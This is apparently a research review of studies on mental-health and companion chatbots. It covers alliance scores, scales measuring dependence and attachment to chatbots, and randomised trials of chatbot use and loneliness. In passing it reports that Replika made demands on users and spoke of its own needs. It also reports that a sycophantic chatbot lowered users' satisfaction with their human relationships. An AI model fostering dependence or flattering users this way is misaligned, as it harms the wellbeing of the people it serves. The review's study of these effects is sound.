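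The difference in anxiety between Kai and the waiting list was also larger for lonelier students, at about 2.9 points in Kai's favour compared with 1.1 for less lonely students. An analysis that the researchers added after the trial suggests that how much students used Kai explains this kind of difference. They combined loneliness, low social support and insecure attachment (difficulty trusting or relying on other people) into one factor. Students who scored higher on it sent more messages (β = 0.41), and students who sent more messages had larger falls in anxiety (β = −0.44). After accounting for the number of messages, the researchers found almost no direct link between the factor and anxiety (β = −0.02).

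Shoshani and colleagues call this full mediation, but the model can't show that sending messages made students less anxious. The students sent the messages during the same 12 weeks in which their anxiety changed. A student who found Kai useless would probably have stopped writing, and she would then appear in the data as a light user who didn't improve. The paper also doesn't report whether the students became less lonely.

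### The Ash studies

Ash is a generative therapy chatbot made by the American company Slingshot AI. Company employees co-wrote two studies of Ash users, neither of which had a control group.

Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used the chatbot Ash. They reworded the WAI-SR, the 12-item alliance questionnaire, to refer to Ash. Alliance scores at week 2 predicted improvement by week 6, accounting for 9% of the variation in depression and 11% in anxiety. These are equivalent to correlations of 0.30 and 0.33, close to the 0.28 in human therapy.

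This is better evidence than a single questionnaire at the end of treatment because people rated the alliance at week 2, four weeks before the final symptom scores. But people could already have started feeling better by week 2. Hull and colleagues don't describe adjusting for this, so early improvement could have raised the alliance score and continued until week 6.

Their finding about how much people used the chatbot is harder to rely on. They sorted people into three groups by how their depression, anxiety, social support and activity changed: 57% didn't respond, 37% improved and 6% improved rapidly. In the two groups that improved, more use went with larger falls in symptoms. This is partly circular because the researchers had used changes in symptoms to form the groups, so it is weak evidence that more use helps.

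*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,284 new users of the chatbot Ash over four weeks. It measured the alliance with one statement, that Ash and the user were working towards goals they both agreed on. The average score rose from 3.38 to 3.64 out of 5. Satisfaction with life and relationships, sleep quality and the number of days people left home also rose slightly.

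A single statement about goals doesn't measure the bond or the tasks. Using only one item also makes it hard to tell how noisy the answers are, because Cronbach's alpha needs at least two. The first answer accounted for only 15% of the variation in the second. That is a correlation of about 0.39, compared with 0.61 for relationship satisfaction over the same period. Either people's views of Ash changed a lot in a month, or many of them answered somewhat haphazardly.

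The researchers also checked for grandiosity, an inflated sense of one's own importance, with one statement, "I have special abilities that others do not". The average barely changed, from 2.19 to 2.18 out of 4. But an average can stay almost the same even when a few people get much worse. If 26 of the 1,284 users had gone from 1 to 3 while everyone else stayed the same, the average would have risen by only 0.04, and the statistical test would probably not have detected the rise.

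The study included only people who answered at both the start and week 4, so it left out those who had given up on Ash by then. Those who stayed used Ash for a median of 2,341 minutes in 28 days, or about 84 minutes a day. Therabot's users averaged about 13 minutes a day.

The Ash figure may include time when the app was open but unused. The median user had 36 sessions and sent 510 messages, or about 14 messages per 65-minute session, which is one every four or five minutes. Ash also accepts speech, so some users may have been talking at length. But the median number of messages was only about twice Therabot's average of 260, while the number of minutes was more than six times as high.

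Van Swearingen and colleagues didn't report whether Ash users with a stronger alliance also felt better. They did find that people who used Ash on more days had slightly better results. Ten extra days of use went with a rise of about 0.2 points in the alliance rating and 0.3 points in life satisfaction (on a scale from 0 to 10), after adjusting for each person's starting score. Each measure of use explained about 2% of the remaining variation in alliance. Days, sessions and minutes explained about 1% of the remaining variation in daily functioning, but the number of messages didn't significantly predict it.

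### People who chose a chatbot themselves

In the Belgian survey, Bernaerts and colleagues found a somewhat stronger link between alliance and frequency of use among students (a rank correlation of 0.36) than among the general public. Longer conversations went with a stronger alliance among students (0.33) but not among the general public (0.03). The student figures are uncertain because more than two-thirds of the 73 students rarely used a chatbot for mental health and none did so daily. The survey didn't measure symptoms, so it can't show whether a strong alliance goes with getting better.

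Reddit posts give some idea of how people feel about the results of AI support. *Like a Therapist, But Not* used language models to label 5,126 posts and excluded neutral ones when analyzing attitudes to AI support. Positive attitudes were closely associated with a good fit on tasks and goals, reports of good results (0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1), trust (0.91) and good replies (0.90), but only weakly with the bond.

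Part of this may have a statistical explanation. People seldom write about a bond they don't have, so the data may contain few weak bonds to compare with the strong ones. But the posts about companionship suggest there is another reason too. They were more often negative than posts about practical support, and they most often included worries about addiction and dependence. However, the study didn't measure anyone's mental health.

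### Four explanations for the same correlation

Alliance could correlate with improvement because a good alliance helps people recover, or because recovering makes them think better of the chatbot. A general attitude, such as optimism, could also lead people to rate both the chatbot and their own mood generously. Or heavy use could improve both the alliance and the person's mood.

Heavy use is the least convincing of these explanations on its own, judging by the figures already reported. If use were the only reason alliance and improvement go together, their correlation would be the product of their separate correlations with use. In the larger Ash study, use correlates at about 0.15 with alliance and 0.10 with functioning after adjustment for starting scores, which would produce a correlation of 0.015. For Kai, the corresponding figures are 0.31 for alliance and 0.39 for anxiety (from the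 loneliness paper's regression), which would produce a correlation of about 0.12. Noisy measures could make these estimates too low, but use alone is unlikely to account for a correlation of 0.3.

There is better evidence that alliance scores reflect a general attitude toward the chatbot. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports a correlation of 0.81 between alliance scores and how acceptable people found the chatbot. People who felt safe and validated also reported a stronger alliance, but first impressions of safety and validation had no clear link with improvement in symptoms. A first impression that the replies were personal did go with more improvement (a correlation of −0.29 with symptom change). The sample was only about 110 people, so the differences between these correlations could be due to chance. Even so, what leads people to rate an alliance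 highly may not help them recover.

Researchers could separate the explanations by measuring alliance and symptoms every week and comparing each person with their own average:

symptoms next week = a + b × alliance this week + c × symptoms this week + error

Here alliance and symptoms are each measured as a person's distance from their usual level. Suppose a cheerful user usually rates the alliance at about 4 and scores about 6 on the PHQ-9, while a gloomier user rates it at about 3 and scores about 12. Across the two users, a stronger alliance goes with less depression. But if neither feels any better after a week in which the alliance was unusually strong, b is zero, and the link between alliance and depression reflects only the users' different temperaments. Including this week's symptoms also guards against mistaking earlier improvement for an effect of the alliance. Collecting weekly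 ratings is feasible, as Luo and colleagues did so for seven weeks in a study of an internet programme.

Weekly data alone can't show whether a stronger alliance causes improvement, because something else may cause both. A user who starts a new relationship may feel warmer towards everyone, including her chatbot, and be less depressed a week later. To account for this, researchers would have to change the alliance themselves by randomly assigning people to different versions of the same chatbot. For example, only one version might check every few days whether the user still wants to work on the same goal.

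| Explanation | What weekly ratings should show | What randomising the style should show |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance helps recovery | A stronger alliance comes before a fall in symptoms | The style that raises the alliance also reduces symptoms |
| Recovery raises the alliance | A fall in symptoms comes before a stronger alliance | Symptoms fall equally with both styles |
| One attitude colours both answers | Both ratings shift in the same week | Self-ratings differ, but a clinician who doesn't know the style sees no difference |
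| Heavy use raises both | Use rises before either rating | The difference disappears when both groups use the chatbot equally |

This kind of trial needs two styles that produce different alliances. Campellone and colleagues randomised people between two versions of Woebot, but both groups ended with a bond score of 3.9, so the trial could not test the effect of a stronger bond.

The trial would also have to be large. Suppose a new style raised the alliance by half a standard deviation, and the whole correlation of 0.28 between alliance and improvement in human therapy were causal. Symptoms would then fall by an extra 0.14 standard deviations, or about 0.8 points on the PHQ-9. Researchers would need about 800 people in each group to detect that reliably. Even if they did detect it, the alliance might not be the cause, because regularly reviewing a goal might help people directly.

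### A dose of treatment or a sign of dependence

Studies of therapy chatbots usually treat high engagement as a good sign. If the program delivers a treatment, users have to receive enough of it to benefit. On this reading, the lonely students who wrote twice as much to Kai got a larger dose and so benefited more.

The same figures could also fit students who were coming to depend on Kai. Shoshani and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that Kai's exercises were meant to draw students' attention to the people around them. About 76% of the Kai group wanted to continue after the trial, perhaps because they found Kai useful or because they would have struggled without it, and many may simply have liked it.

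Chatbot use can grow without anyone intending it. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal ones. One participant noticed the change only when they wondered "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" Several worried about becoming dependent but kept using the chatbots. Vecchione and colleagues attribute this partly to design, including constant validation and few natural stopping points.

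But they also found people who couldn't afford therapy or didn't want to burden their friends. These people may use the chatbot heavily mainly because they lack alternatives. A student with nobody to call at midnight will write more to Kai than one whose roommate is still awake, even if neither finds it hard to stop.

Treatment should eventually become unnecessary, and Ash's pilot partly fits that expectation. Average use fell from 82 messages a week in the first six weeks to 12 between week 7 and month 6, while depression and anxiety were still well below their starting levels after a year. But the pilot had no control group, so some people might have recovered without Ash. Others may have stopped using it because it wasn't helping.

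The larger Ash study also offers some evidence that users don't withdraw from everyday life. Adjusting for how often people went out at the start, those who used the app on more days left home slightly more often at week 4, by about 0.16 days a week for every ten extra days of use. But going to work counts as leaving home, so this measure can't show whether people confide in anyone other than Ash.

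When researchers pay people to use a chatbot, need and habit affect use less. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot that paid people $50 a week to spend at least an hour with the program. Their use correlated only weakly with symptom change (−0.08 to −0.13), and none of the correlations was statistically significant. We would expect this if the stronger correlations elsewhere were due more to people's reasons for using a chatbot than to the extra use itself. However, the payments also made people's use more alike, which can weaken a correlation, and the sample was so small that the true correlation could plausibly be as strong as −0.3.

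The same answer to a questionnaire item can reflect either healthy use of a chatbot or dependence on it. Hull and colleagues asked users how true it was that Ash came to mind when they were distressed, and on average users said it was moderately true. Psychotherapists would usually welcome this answer, because a client who remembers what her therapist said can use the advice on her own. But someone who thinks of Ash whenever she is upset and can't settle until she opens the app could give the same answer. To tell these users apart, researchers need to ask whether they can cope when the app is unavailable, a kind of question included in dependence scales.

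## Questionnaires for dependence on a chatbot

The first item of the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale (AICDS) is about feeling anxious or uncomfortable without AI chatbots. A student with an essay due tomorrow could agree with it as strongly as a man who has nobody else to talk to. Most research on the subject has studied students. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, 20 of which had college or university students as participants.

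### Scales adapted from addiction research

The quickest way to write a dependence scale is to take one about another technology and replace the technology's name. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects* adapts eight items from a short smartphone addiction scale to be about AI. One is about having tried and failed to spend less time on it.

Many questionnaires for chatbot dependence follow the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components of behavioural addiction. Someone addicted to a video game, for example, thinks about it constantly (salience), needs to play for longer to get the same effect (tolerance) and feels bad when they can't play (withdrawal). They play to change their mood (mood modification), let the game interfere with the rest of their life (conflict) and go back to it after trying to stop (relapse).

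Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, started from these components. They also asked 64 Chinese students how dependent they felt on conversational AI, from 1 to 9, and interviewed the 31 who scored above the average of 7.88. They wrote 51 items based on the interviews and seven existing questionnaires. Five of those questionnaires were about smartphones, social media, short videos, games or the internet. The other two were about chatbots but were adaptations of social media and smartphone scales.

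The Conversational AI Dependence Scale (CAIDS) kept 20 items from a longer draft after factor analysis of 547 students' answers. The table that Chen and colleagues corrected in October 2025 lists five items on uncontrollable use, five on withdrawal, four on mood and six on negative effects on relationships, work and thinking. The draft also had five items on "virtual intimacy", but intimacy is not one of the four final factors, so the CAIDS gives no separate score for emotional closeness to a chatbot.

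The AICDS is shorter, with eight items and a single score. Zhang, Yin and colleagues published the original in 2025. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* (Barrios, Torales and colleagues, 2026) tested a Spanish version on 200 students in Paraguay. The average total was 21.84 on a possible range of 8 to 56, and "strongly disagree" was the most common answer to every item. Only 5% of these students used chatbots mainly for emotional support.

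Shen, Liu and Yan (2026), in *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, gave the AICDS to 395 adults in China. The adults' average answer of 3.90 out of 7 corresponds to a total score of about 31, nearly one standard deviation above the Paraguayan students' average. The adults in China may rely on chatbots more, but they were also older, came from a paid online panel and answered in another language, and neither paper tests measurement invariance between the two countries.

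### Scales adapted from attachment research

Attachment theory began as an account of how infants bond with their caregivers, and psychologists later extended it to relationships with partners, pets and gods. An attachment figure is someone a person wants to be near, turns to for comfort when upset (a safe haven) and relies on while trying new things (a secure base). Adults differ in attachment anxiety (worry about being abandoned or not loved enough) and attachment avoidance (discomfort with closeness).

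Yang and Oshio (2025) used this theory to write the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (EHARS). They first asked 56 young Chinese adults what role AI played in their lives. They report that 77% used AI as a safe haven, but nearly all of these people were counted because they said they would count on AI for advice, an answer given by 75% of the whole group. Only 20% wanted AI with them when they felt upset. The paper also reports that 75% used AI as a secure base, which can't be right. Nine people chose one of the two secure-base answers and 22 chose the other, so the total is at most 31 of 56, or 55%.

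Yang and Oshio took items from questionnaires about human partners and pets, and added some based on what users told them. Sixty-three people rated 20 candidate items, and Yang and Oshio kept seven after factor analysis. Four measure attachment anxiety, such as needing shows of affection from AI to feel accepted. Three measure avoidance, such as not feeling comfortable opening up to AI. An item about worrying about becoming dependent on AI was dropped. Cronbach's alpha for the anxiety items was 0.90 in the sample of 63 but 0.69 in a larger sample of 242.

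Two different questionnaires are called the AI Attachment Scale, and both have 15 items and three factors. Cheng and Yu (2026) measure emotional support, separation distress and the secure base. Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2025), in *Attachment to artificial intelligence*, measure emotional closeness, social substitution (turning to AI in place of people) and normative regard. A paper that reports "AI Attachment Scale" scores without specifying the questionnaire could have used either.

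| Scale | Items | People who answered | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIDS | 20, rated 1 to 6 | 547 and 687 Chinese students | Uncontrollability, withdrawal, mood modification, negative impact |
| AICDS, Spanish version | 8, rated 1 to 7 | 200 students in Paraguay | One total |
| AI Attachment Scale, Cheng and Yu | 15 | 531 and 375 people | Emotional support, separation distress, secure base |
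| AI Attachment Scale, Kasturiratna and Hartanto | 15 | 1,259 people in Singapore and the US | Emotional closeness, social substitution, normative regard |
| EHARS | 7, rated 1 to 7 | 63 and 242 Chinese adults | Attachment anxiety, attachment avoidance |

The CAIDS, the AICDS and the EHARS have no clinical cutoff, so a score can show that someone is above average but not that anything is wrong. Chen and colleagues describe Chinese students' dependence as relatively high. In their validation sample of 687, the average was 3.83 on a scale with a midpoint of 3.5.

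### What users describe

Few of these items came from people who use companion chatbots, but those users describe much of what the items cover. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analysed Reddit posts by teenagers who used Character.AI. Some had deleted the app and reinstalled it several times. In 36 posts (about 11%), the writer asked other users how to quit.

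None of the eight AICDS items is about trying to stop, so a teenager who had reinstalled Character.AI six times could not report that on the scale. The closest match is an item about trying to cut down on AI and never managing it for long, from the 22-item AI Dependence Scale, which *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* used.

Older research includes examples of separation distress. Diel and colleagues describe interviews with 58 users of Soulmate, a companion chatbot that shut down. Users compared the loss to the death of a loved one, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. In separate interviews with 14 Replika users, participants said they had bonded with the chatbot because they were distressed, lacked company and found it empathetic.

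A Replika forum study that Diel and colleagues also summarise found that Replika told users about its own needs and made demands on them, which may have encouraged dependence. The attachment scales may miss this. Yang and Oshio designed the EHARS for a one-sided relationship in which the AI gives support and the person receives it. None of its seven items would identify a user who can't delete the app because she thinks it would be lonely without her.

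### A heavy user who is not dependent

A hypothetical user, Irene, has severe arthritis and can't leave home alone. She talks to a general-purpose chatbot for about an hour every evening. It helps her with benefit forms and goes through her exercises with her. It also suggested that she ring her sister, which she now does every Sunday. She sleeps better than she did a year ago. If the chatbot disappeared, she would miss it badly.

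Irene is a heavy user, because she talks to the chatbot a lot. She relies on it for practical help, since the forms would take her days without it. She is also attached to it, because she looks forward to the conversation and finds it comforting. But she isn't emotionally dependent on it, because it causes her no distress and she now talks to her sister more than before. She would still be in a difficult position if the company closed the service.

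Tom, who confides only in his chatbot and has stopped returning his friends' calls, could get the same AICDS total as Irene.

| AICDS item, paraphrased from the Spanish | Irene | Irene's reason | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would feel anxious or uncomfortable without it | 5 | Would miss the evening talk | 6 |
| I need to open it before starting a task | 2 | Only for forms | 1 |
| Without it I would struggle to get information | 5 | Can't get to the library or advice centre | 2 |
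| I ask for its help even with easy tasks | 4 | Typing hurts her hands | 2 |
| I would rather spend time on it than on other people or activities | 2 | Prefers her sister | 6 |
| I keep it open in the background | 6 | Leaves the tablet on | 3 |
| I spend more and more time on it | 2 | An hour a day since spring | 6 |
| Life without it would be uncomfortable | 6 | Life would be harder | 6 |
| **Total** | **32** | | **32** |

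A score of 32 is about one standard deviation above the Paraguayan average and almost exactly average for the Chinese sample. A single total can't show that most of Irene's points come from her disability, while Tom's come largely from preferring the chatbot to people and spending more and more time on it, which are the answers that ought to worry a clinician.

The EHARS handles Irene's case better. She doesn't ask her chatbot for affection or wish that it loved her, so she might answer 2, 2, 1 and 1 on the four anxiety items. Her mean would be 1.5, below Yang and Oshio's sample average of 2.26. She opens up to the chatbot easily, so she might answer 2, 3 and 2 on the avoidance items, for a mean of 2.33 against an average of 3.95. Attachment researchers call this combination of low anxiety and low avoidance secure. Irene therefore has a healthy attachment according to the EHARS, even though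 she scores as more dependent than most Paraguayan students on the other scale.

Tom might average 3.5 for anxiety, which is high but perhaps lower than expected. Two of the four anxiety items are about how often the user asks AI for affection or commitment, and Tom's chatbot offers both without being asked. The most attached users of a more affectionate chatbot therefore have less reason to agree with those items.

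Frequent use and emotional need appear to be largely separate. Yang and Oshio found practically no correlation between attachment anxiety towards AI and how often people used it (−0.03). In *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, the uncontrollability score correlated at 0.44 with frequency of use but only 0.13 with loneliness, while the negative impact score correlated at 0.21 with frequency of use and 0.46 with loneliness. The CAIDS total adds these two scores together, so it combines a measure of how much students use AI with one more closely related to how their lives are going.

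### The dispute over calling it an addiction

In *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025), Víctor Ciudad-Fernández, Cora von Hammerstein and Joël Billieux object to the idea of chatbot addiction. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these critics see too little evidence that users suffer negative consequences or function less well.

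Their objection matters because a scale adapted from addiction research can give high scores to people who are unharmed. Suppose a student gives the highest answer, 6, to all 14 CAIDS items on control, withdrawal and mood, and the lowest, 1, to all six on negative impact. Her average is (14 × 6 + 6 × 1) / 20 = 4.5, well above the sample's 3.83. Yet Chen and colleagues define dependence as involving significant impairment. The World Health Organization's criteria for gaming disorder are stricter. They include continuing to play despite negative consequences, and the pattern normally has to last 12 months.

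Dependence questionnaires can make ordinary use look like an illness. Diel and colleagues cite a survey in which 76% of 1,000 chatbot users showed light to moderate dependence. If three-quarters of users are at least slightly dependent, the label does not identify the people who need help. Diel and colleagues add that nobody has checked dependence scores against clinical descriptions or third-party judgement. The older scales have the same weakness. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) notes that the leading social media questionnaires take their criteria from substance use disorders and produce a single total score, and that recent evidence casts doubt on this approach.

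Some scales also mix practical with emotional reliance. The 22-item AI Dependence Scale counts feeling uneasy or insecure without AI's help as emotional dependence, although a student might feel that way only before an exam. Shen, Liu and Yan acknowledge that the AICDS can't distinguish productive from compulsive use, and they treat high scores as a sign of reliance, not of addiction or harm. Barrios and colleagues also warn against treating frequent use as a problem in itself.

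Inconsistent labels also make this literature hard to interpret. Some of the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed use the term "dependence" but define it as addiction, compulsive use or overreliance, and others don't define it at all. The results became easier to interpret when the reviewers regrouped the studies by what their questionnaires actually measured. Addiction-like use was associated with depression, loneliness and low self-esteem, while cognitive reliance was associated with academic stress and trust in AI. Emotional dependence was associated with loneliness, anxious attachment and seeing the AI as humanlike.

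Shen, Huang and colleagues wrote their Reddit study partly to reply to the critics. They analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 forums in which people described addictive chatbot use. Users said that their chatbot use conflicted with other parts of their lives and that they relapsed after trying to stop. Some used chatbots to escape into role-play, some used them as companions, and others couldn't stop asking questions. Different strategies seemed to help different groups, and replacing the chatbot with another activity looked more promising for the role-play users.

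These accounts are good evidence that some people are distressed by their own use and have tried and failed to stop. They can't show how common this is, because the researchers searched for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession". They also don't support the scales. The accounts are convincing because they describe harm and failed attempts to quit, but the AICDS has no items on these and only a minority of the CAIDS items cover them. The critics therefore have a stronger case against the questionnaires than against the idea that some people have a problem.

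Newer scales are designed to separate the two kinds of reliance. The 12-item LLM-D12 scores instrumental and relationship dependency separately. One instrumental item in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version* (2026) is about feeling less confident in one's decisions without the model. In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* (2026), people who used a language model several times a day had higher instrumental scores than those who used one less than daily, but their relationship scores were no different. One would expect this if most heavy users are busy rather than lonely. However, the standard scoring also allows researchers to add the two scores into a total, which would hide the difference.

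The five-item scale in *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence* (Wei, Chueng and Liu, 2026) leaves out task use and time spent. The study had 5,855 participants, and scores were comparable between the sexes and between school stages. It would take interviews or follow-up to find out whether high scorers are worse off.

### When a good bond looks like a warning

A user who feels that a chatbot cares about her gets a higher alliance score on the WAI-SR. A similar feeling can also raise her score on an attachment scale, where researchers may see it as a risk.

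| What the user reports | On an alliance form or in a therapy study | On a dependence or attachment scale |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to it lifts my mood | The treatment is helping | Mood modification, so more dependence (CAIDS) |
| It cares about me and accepts me | A stronger bond (WAI-SR) | Attachment anxiety, if I need its affection to feel accepted (EHARS) |
| I think of it when I'm upset | I may be using what I learned (the Ash study) | Salience, if I think of it constantly (addiction theory) |
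| I can open up to it | More openness, so a stronger alliance (mARM) | Less avoidance, so a more secure attachment (EHARS) |

The mood items are the hardest to defend in a trial of a therapy chatbot, because the program is meant to improve mood. If a depressed user's answers to all four items rose from 1 to 6 and her other answers stayed the same, her CAIDS average would rise by one point, or about one standard deviation. Researchers who used the total score as a safety measure would record her recovery as growing dependence.

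The two items on acceptance conflict less than they appear to, because the WAI-SR item is about whether the chatbot cares, while the EHARS item is about whether the user needs it to show affection before she can feel accepted by anyone. Irene could agree with the first and disagree with the second, but Tom would agree with both. Researchers could give both questionnaires to the same people and check how often the answers differ. A high alliance score would be a reason for concern if nearly everyone with a strong bond also reported needing the chatbot's affection to feel accepted. If few did, the alliance score alone would be weak evidence for or against dependence.

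A high attachment score isn't necessarily a bad sign. Kasturiratna and Hartanto found that people who were more attached to AI tended to be lonelier and more socially anxious, but also reported more positive feelings and greater satisfaction with life. Cheng and Yu offer their scale partly as guidance for the emotional design of chatbots, so a designer might well aim for a high score. A company could advertise its users' strong bond with a chatbot while a critic cited the same users' attachment scores as evidence of harm, without either having asked whether those users had tried to stop using it.

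## Whether chatbot use causes dependence or isolation

People who score high on scales of chatbot dependence tend to be lonelier than others. This may be because chatbots make people lonely or because lonely people turn to chatbots. Randomised trials are the best way to tell which, provided they measure contact with other people as well as loneliness, since one can change without the other.

### Giving people a chatbot or taking it away

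*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Both groups spent the time alone and typing, so a difference between them should come from the conversation.

After three weeks, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure that covers friendships, family and belonging. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 5) and after two, but not after three. Talking to Replika may have made them want human company more, or it may have left them wanting something it couldn't provide.

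Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered had continued using it, compared with 62% of the Wordle players. Replika was therefore less habit-forming than Wordle for these participants, but they hadn't sought out a companion, and the researchers paid them to talk to one for three weeks. The result doesn't rule out dependence in a minority of users or in people who choose to use a companion.

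The trial could also have missed a small effect. With about 78 people per group at the end, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

d = 2.8 × √(2 / 78) ≈ 0.45

To detect an effect of 0.1 as reliably, the researchers would have needed almost 1,600 people per group.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, which also reported more support from other people (0.10 SD) and more frequent contact in person (0.18 SD). On average, the 14-day group did not spend significantly more time socialising, although its lead over the one-day group grew during the fortnight. Abstaining didn't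 significantly change people's emotional state.

About 84% of these participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so few of them can have been giving up a chatbot they confided in. In 7.7% of answers to an open question, people in the 14-day group said they asked other people for things they would otherwise have asked AI for, such as a recipe. If that explains the result, a chatbot can reduce human contact even when users don't become attached to it.

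This is the best evidence so far that using AI makes people slightly more isolated, but it relies on self-reports from participants who knew which group they were in. Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group reported spending much less time on AI than the comparison group (0.43 standard deviations), but ChatGPT records shared by about half of the participants showed no significant difference. Both results could be right, since the records were incomplete and covered only ChatGPT. But if participants exaggerated how little they were using AI, they may also have exaggerated how sociable they had become.

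Dropout was also uneven, with about 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the comparison group missing the final survey. This may be because the 14-day group could earn $80 for abstaining and the comparison group only $5.71. If abstaining had no effect and similar people dropped out of both groups, dropout alone could produce the observed gap only if those people were about half a standard deviation less lonely at the end than the average participant, which is a large difference for two weeks. Dropout could more easily explain the gap if different kinds of people dropped out of each group.

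The trial also can't show that AI in particular was responsible. Some participants credited more free time or fewer distractions from their devices, and blocking YouTube for two weeks might have had the same effect. A third group that gave up another absorbing website would have tested this.

The two trials are compatible. An effect of 0.10 is far too small for Guingrich and Graziano's trial to have detected, and their trial added ten minutes of Replika a day, while Zhao and colleagues removed every AI service. Zhao and colleagues also found that abstaining reduced loneliness more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer. Newer users may still ask their friends for things, such as recipes, that longer-term users ask ChatGPT for.

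### Changing how the chatbot behaves

Most of the other trials randomised people between versions of a chatbot. Comparing the groups can show which designs make people more attached, but it can't show whether chatbot use makes people lonelier if every version has the same effect.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how hard a chatbot tried to form a relationship. They used a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers (v) that researchers add to a model's internal activity as it writes:

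new activity = original activity + λ × v

At λ = 1 the chatbot joked, described feelings and lived experiences, and confided in the user. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five values of λ and to either personal topics or British politics. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

Warm versions (λ above 0) increased attachment. On scales from 0 to 100, people who used them were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people who used the cold versions, nearly 6 points more eager to seek AI companionship in future, and felt 10 points more understood. As the novelty wore off, the warm versions' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth.

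Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth (λ = 0.5) and was lower for the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already close to the level that produced the most attachment.

After four weeks, the warm and cold groups showed no measurable difference in mental health. They differed by 0.00 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.05) in emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and well-being, and by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) in social health, which combined loneliness and social connection. People who discussed personal topics had slightly worse emotional health at the end than those who discussed politics (−0.06).

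Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants showed signals of "dependency formation", meaning that they wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. This is lower than the 28% expected if the two trends were unrelated, given that wanting rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person fitted the pattern, and warmth combined with personal topics produced one more for every 11. Neither distress nor disruption to daily life is part of the pattern, so it falls well short of emotional dependence.

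Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, varied how much a chatbot agreed with users rather than how warm it was. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. The sycophantic version affirmed people's views, while the neutral one set out several perspectives. People who used the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). They spent no less time with other people.

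A diary of social contact would not record this effect. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. Friends hadn't become less understanding, but people could now compare them with a chatbot that never disagreed. Three weeks is too short to tell whether lower satisfaction eventually leads people to see their friends less.

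### Heavy use in the OpenAI and MIT trial

People often cite a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI as evidence that heavy chatbot use makes people lonely and dependent. In Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomised whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether they discussed personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. They did not randomise how long people talked, and they had no comparison group that did not use ChatGPT.

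Participants rated their loneliness, how much they socialised with people, their emotional dependence on the chatbot (how distressing separation was and how much they needed it) and their problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences). The table gives regression coefficients adjusted for starting scores. A dash means Fang and colleagues reported no significant difference.

| Outcome | Neutral voice or text (randomised) | Engaging voice or text (randomised) | Personal or open topics (randomised) | More time per day (chosen by participants) |
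|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | – | – | – | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

In the last column, all four outcomes are worse for people who talked longer, but the longer use may not be the cause. Suppose a participant's partner leaves her in the second week. She will probably be lonelier at the end of the month, see fewer people and spend longer talking to ChatGPT, even if ChatGPT does her no harm. Adjusting for her loneliness on day one doesn't account for this, because the breakup came later.

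The coefficients in the randomised columns come from models that adjust for time spent, and people talked for longer by voice (5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one, against 4.4 by text). If voice makes people talk longer, and talking longer makes them dependent, this adjustment removes part of voice's harm from the estimate. The figures therefore compare voice with text at equal use, and may make voice look better than a comparison that included the effect of the extra time.

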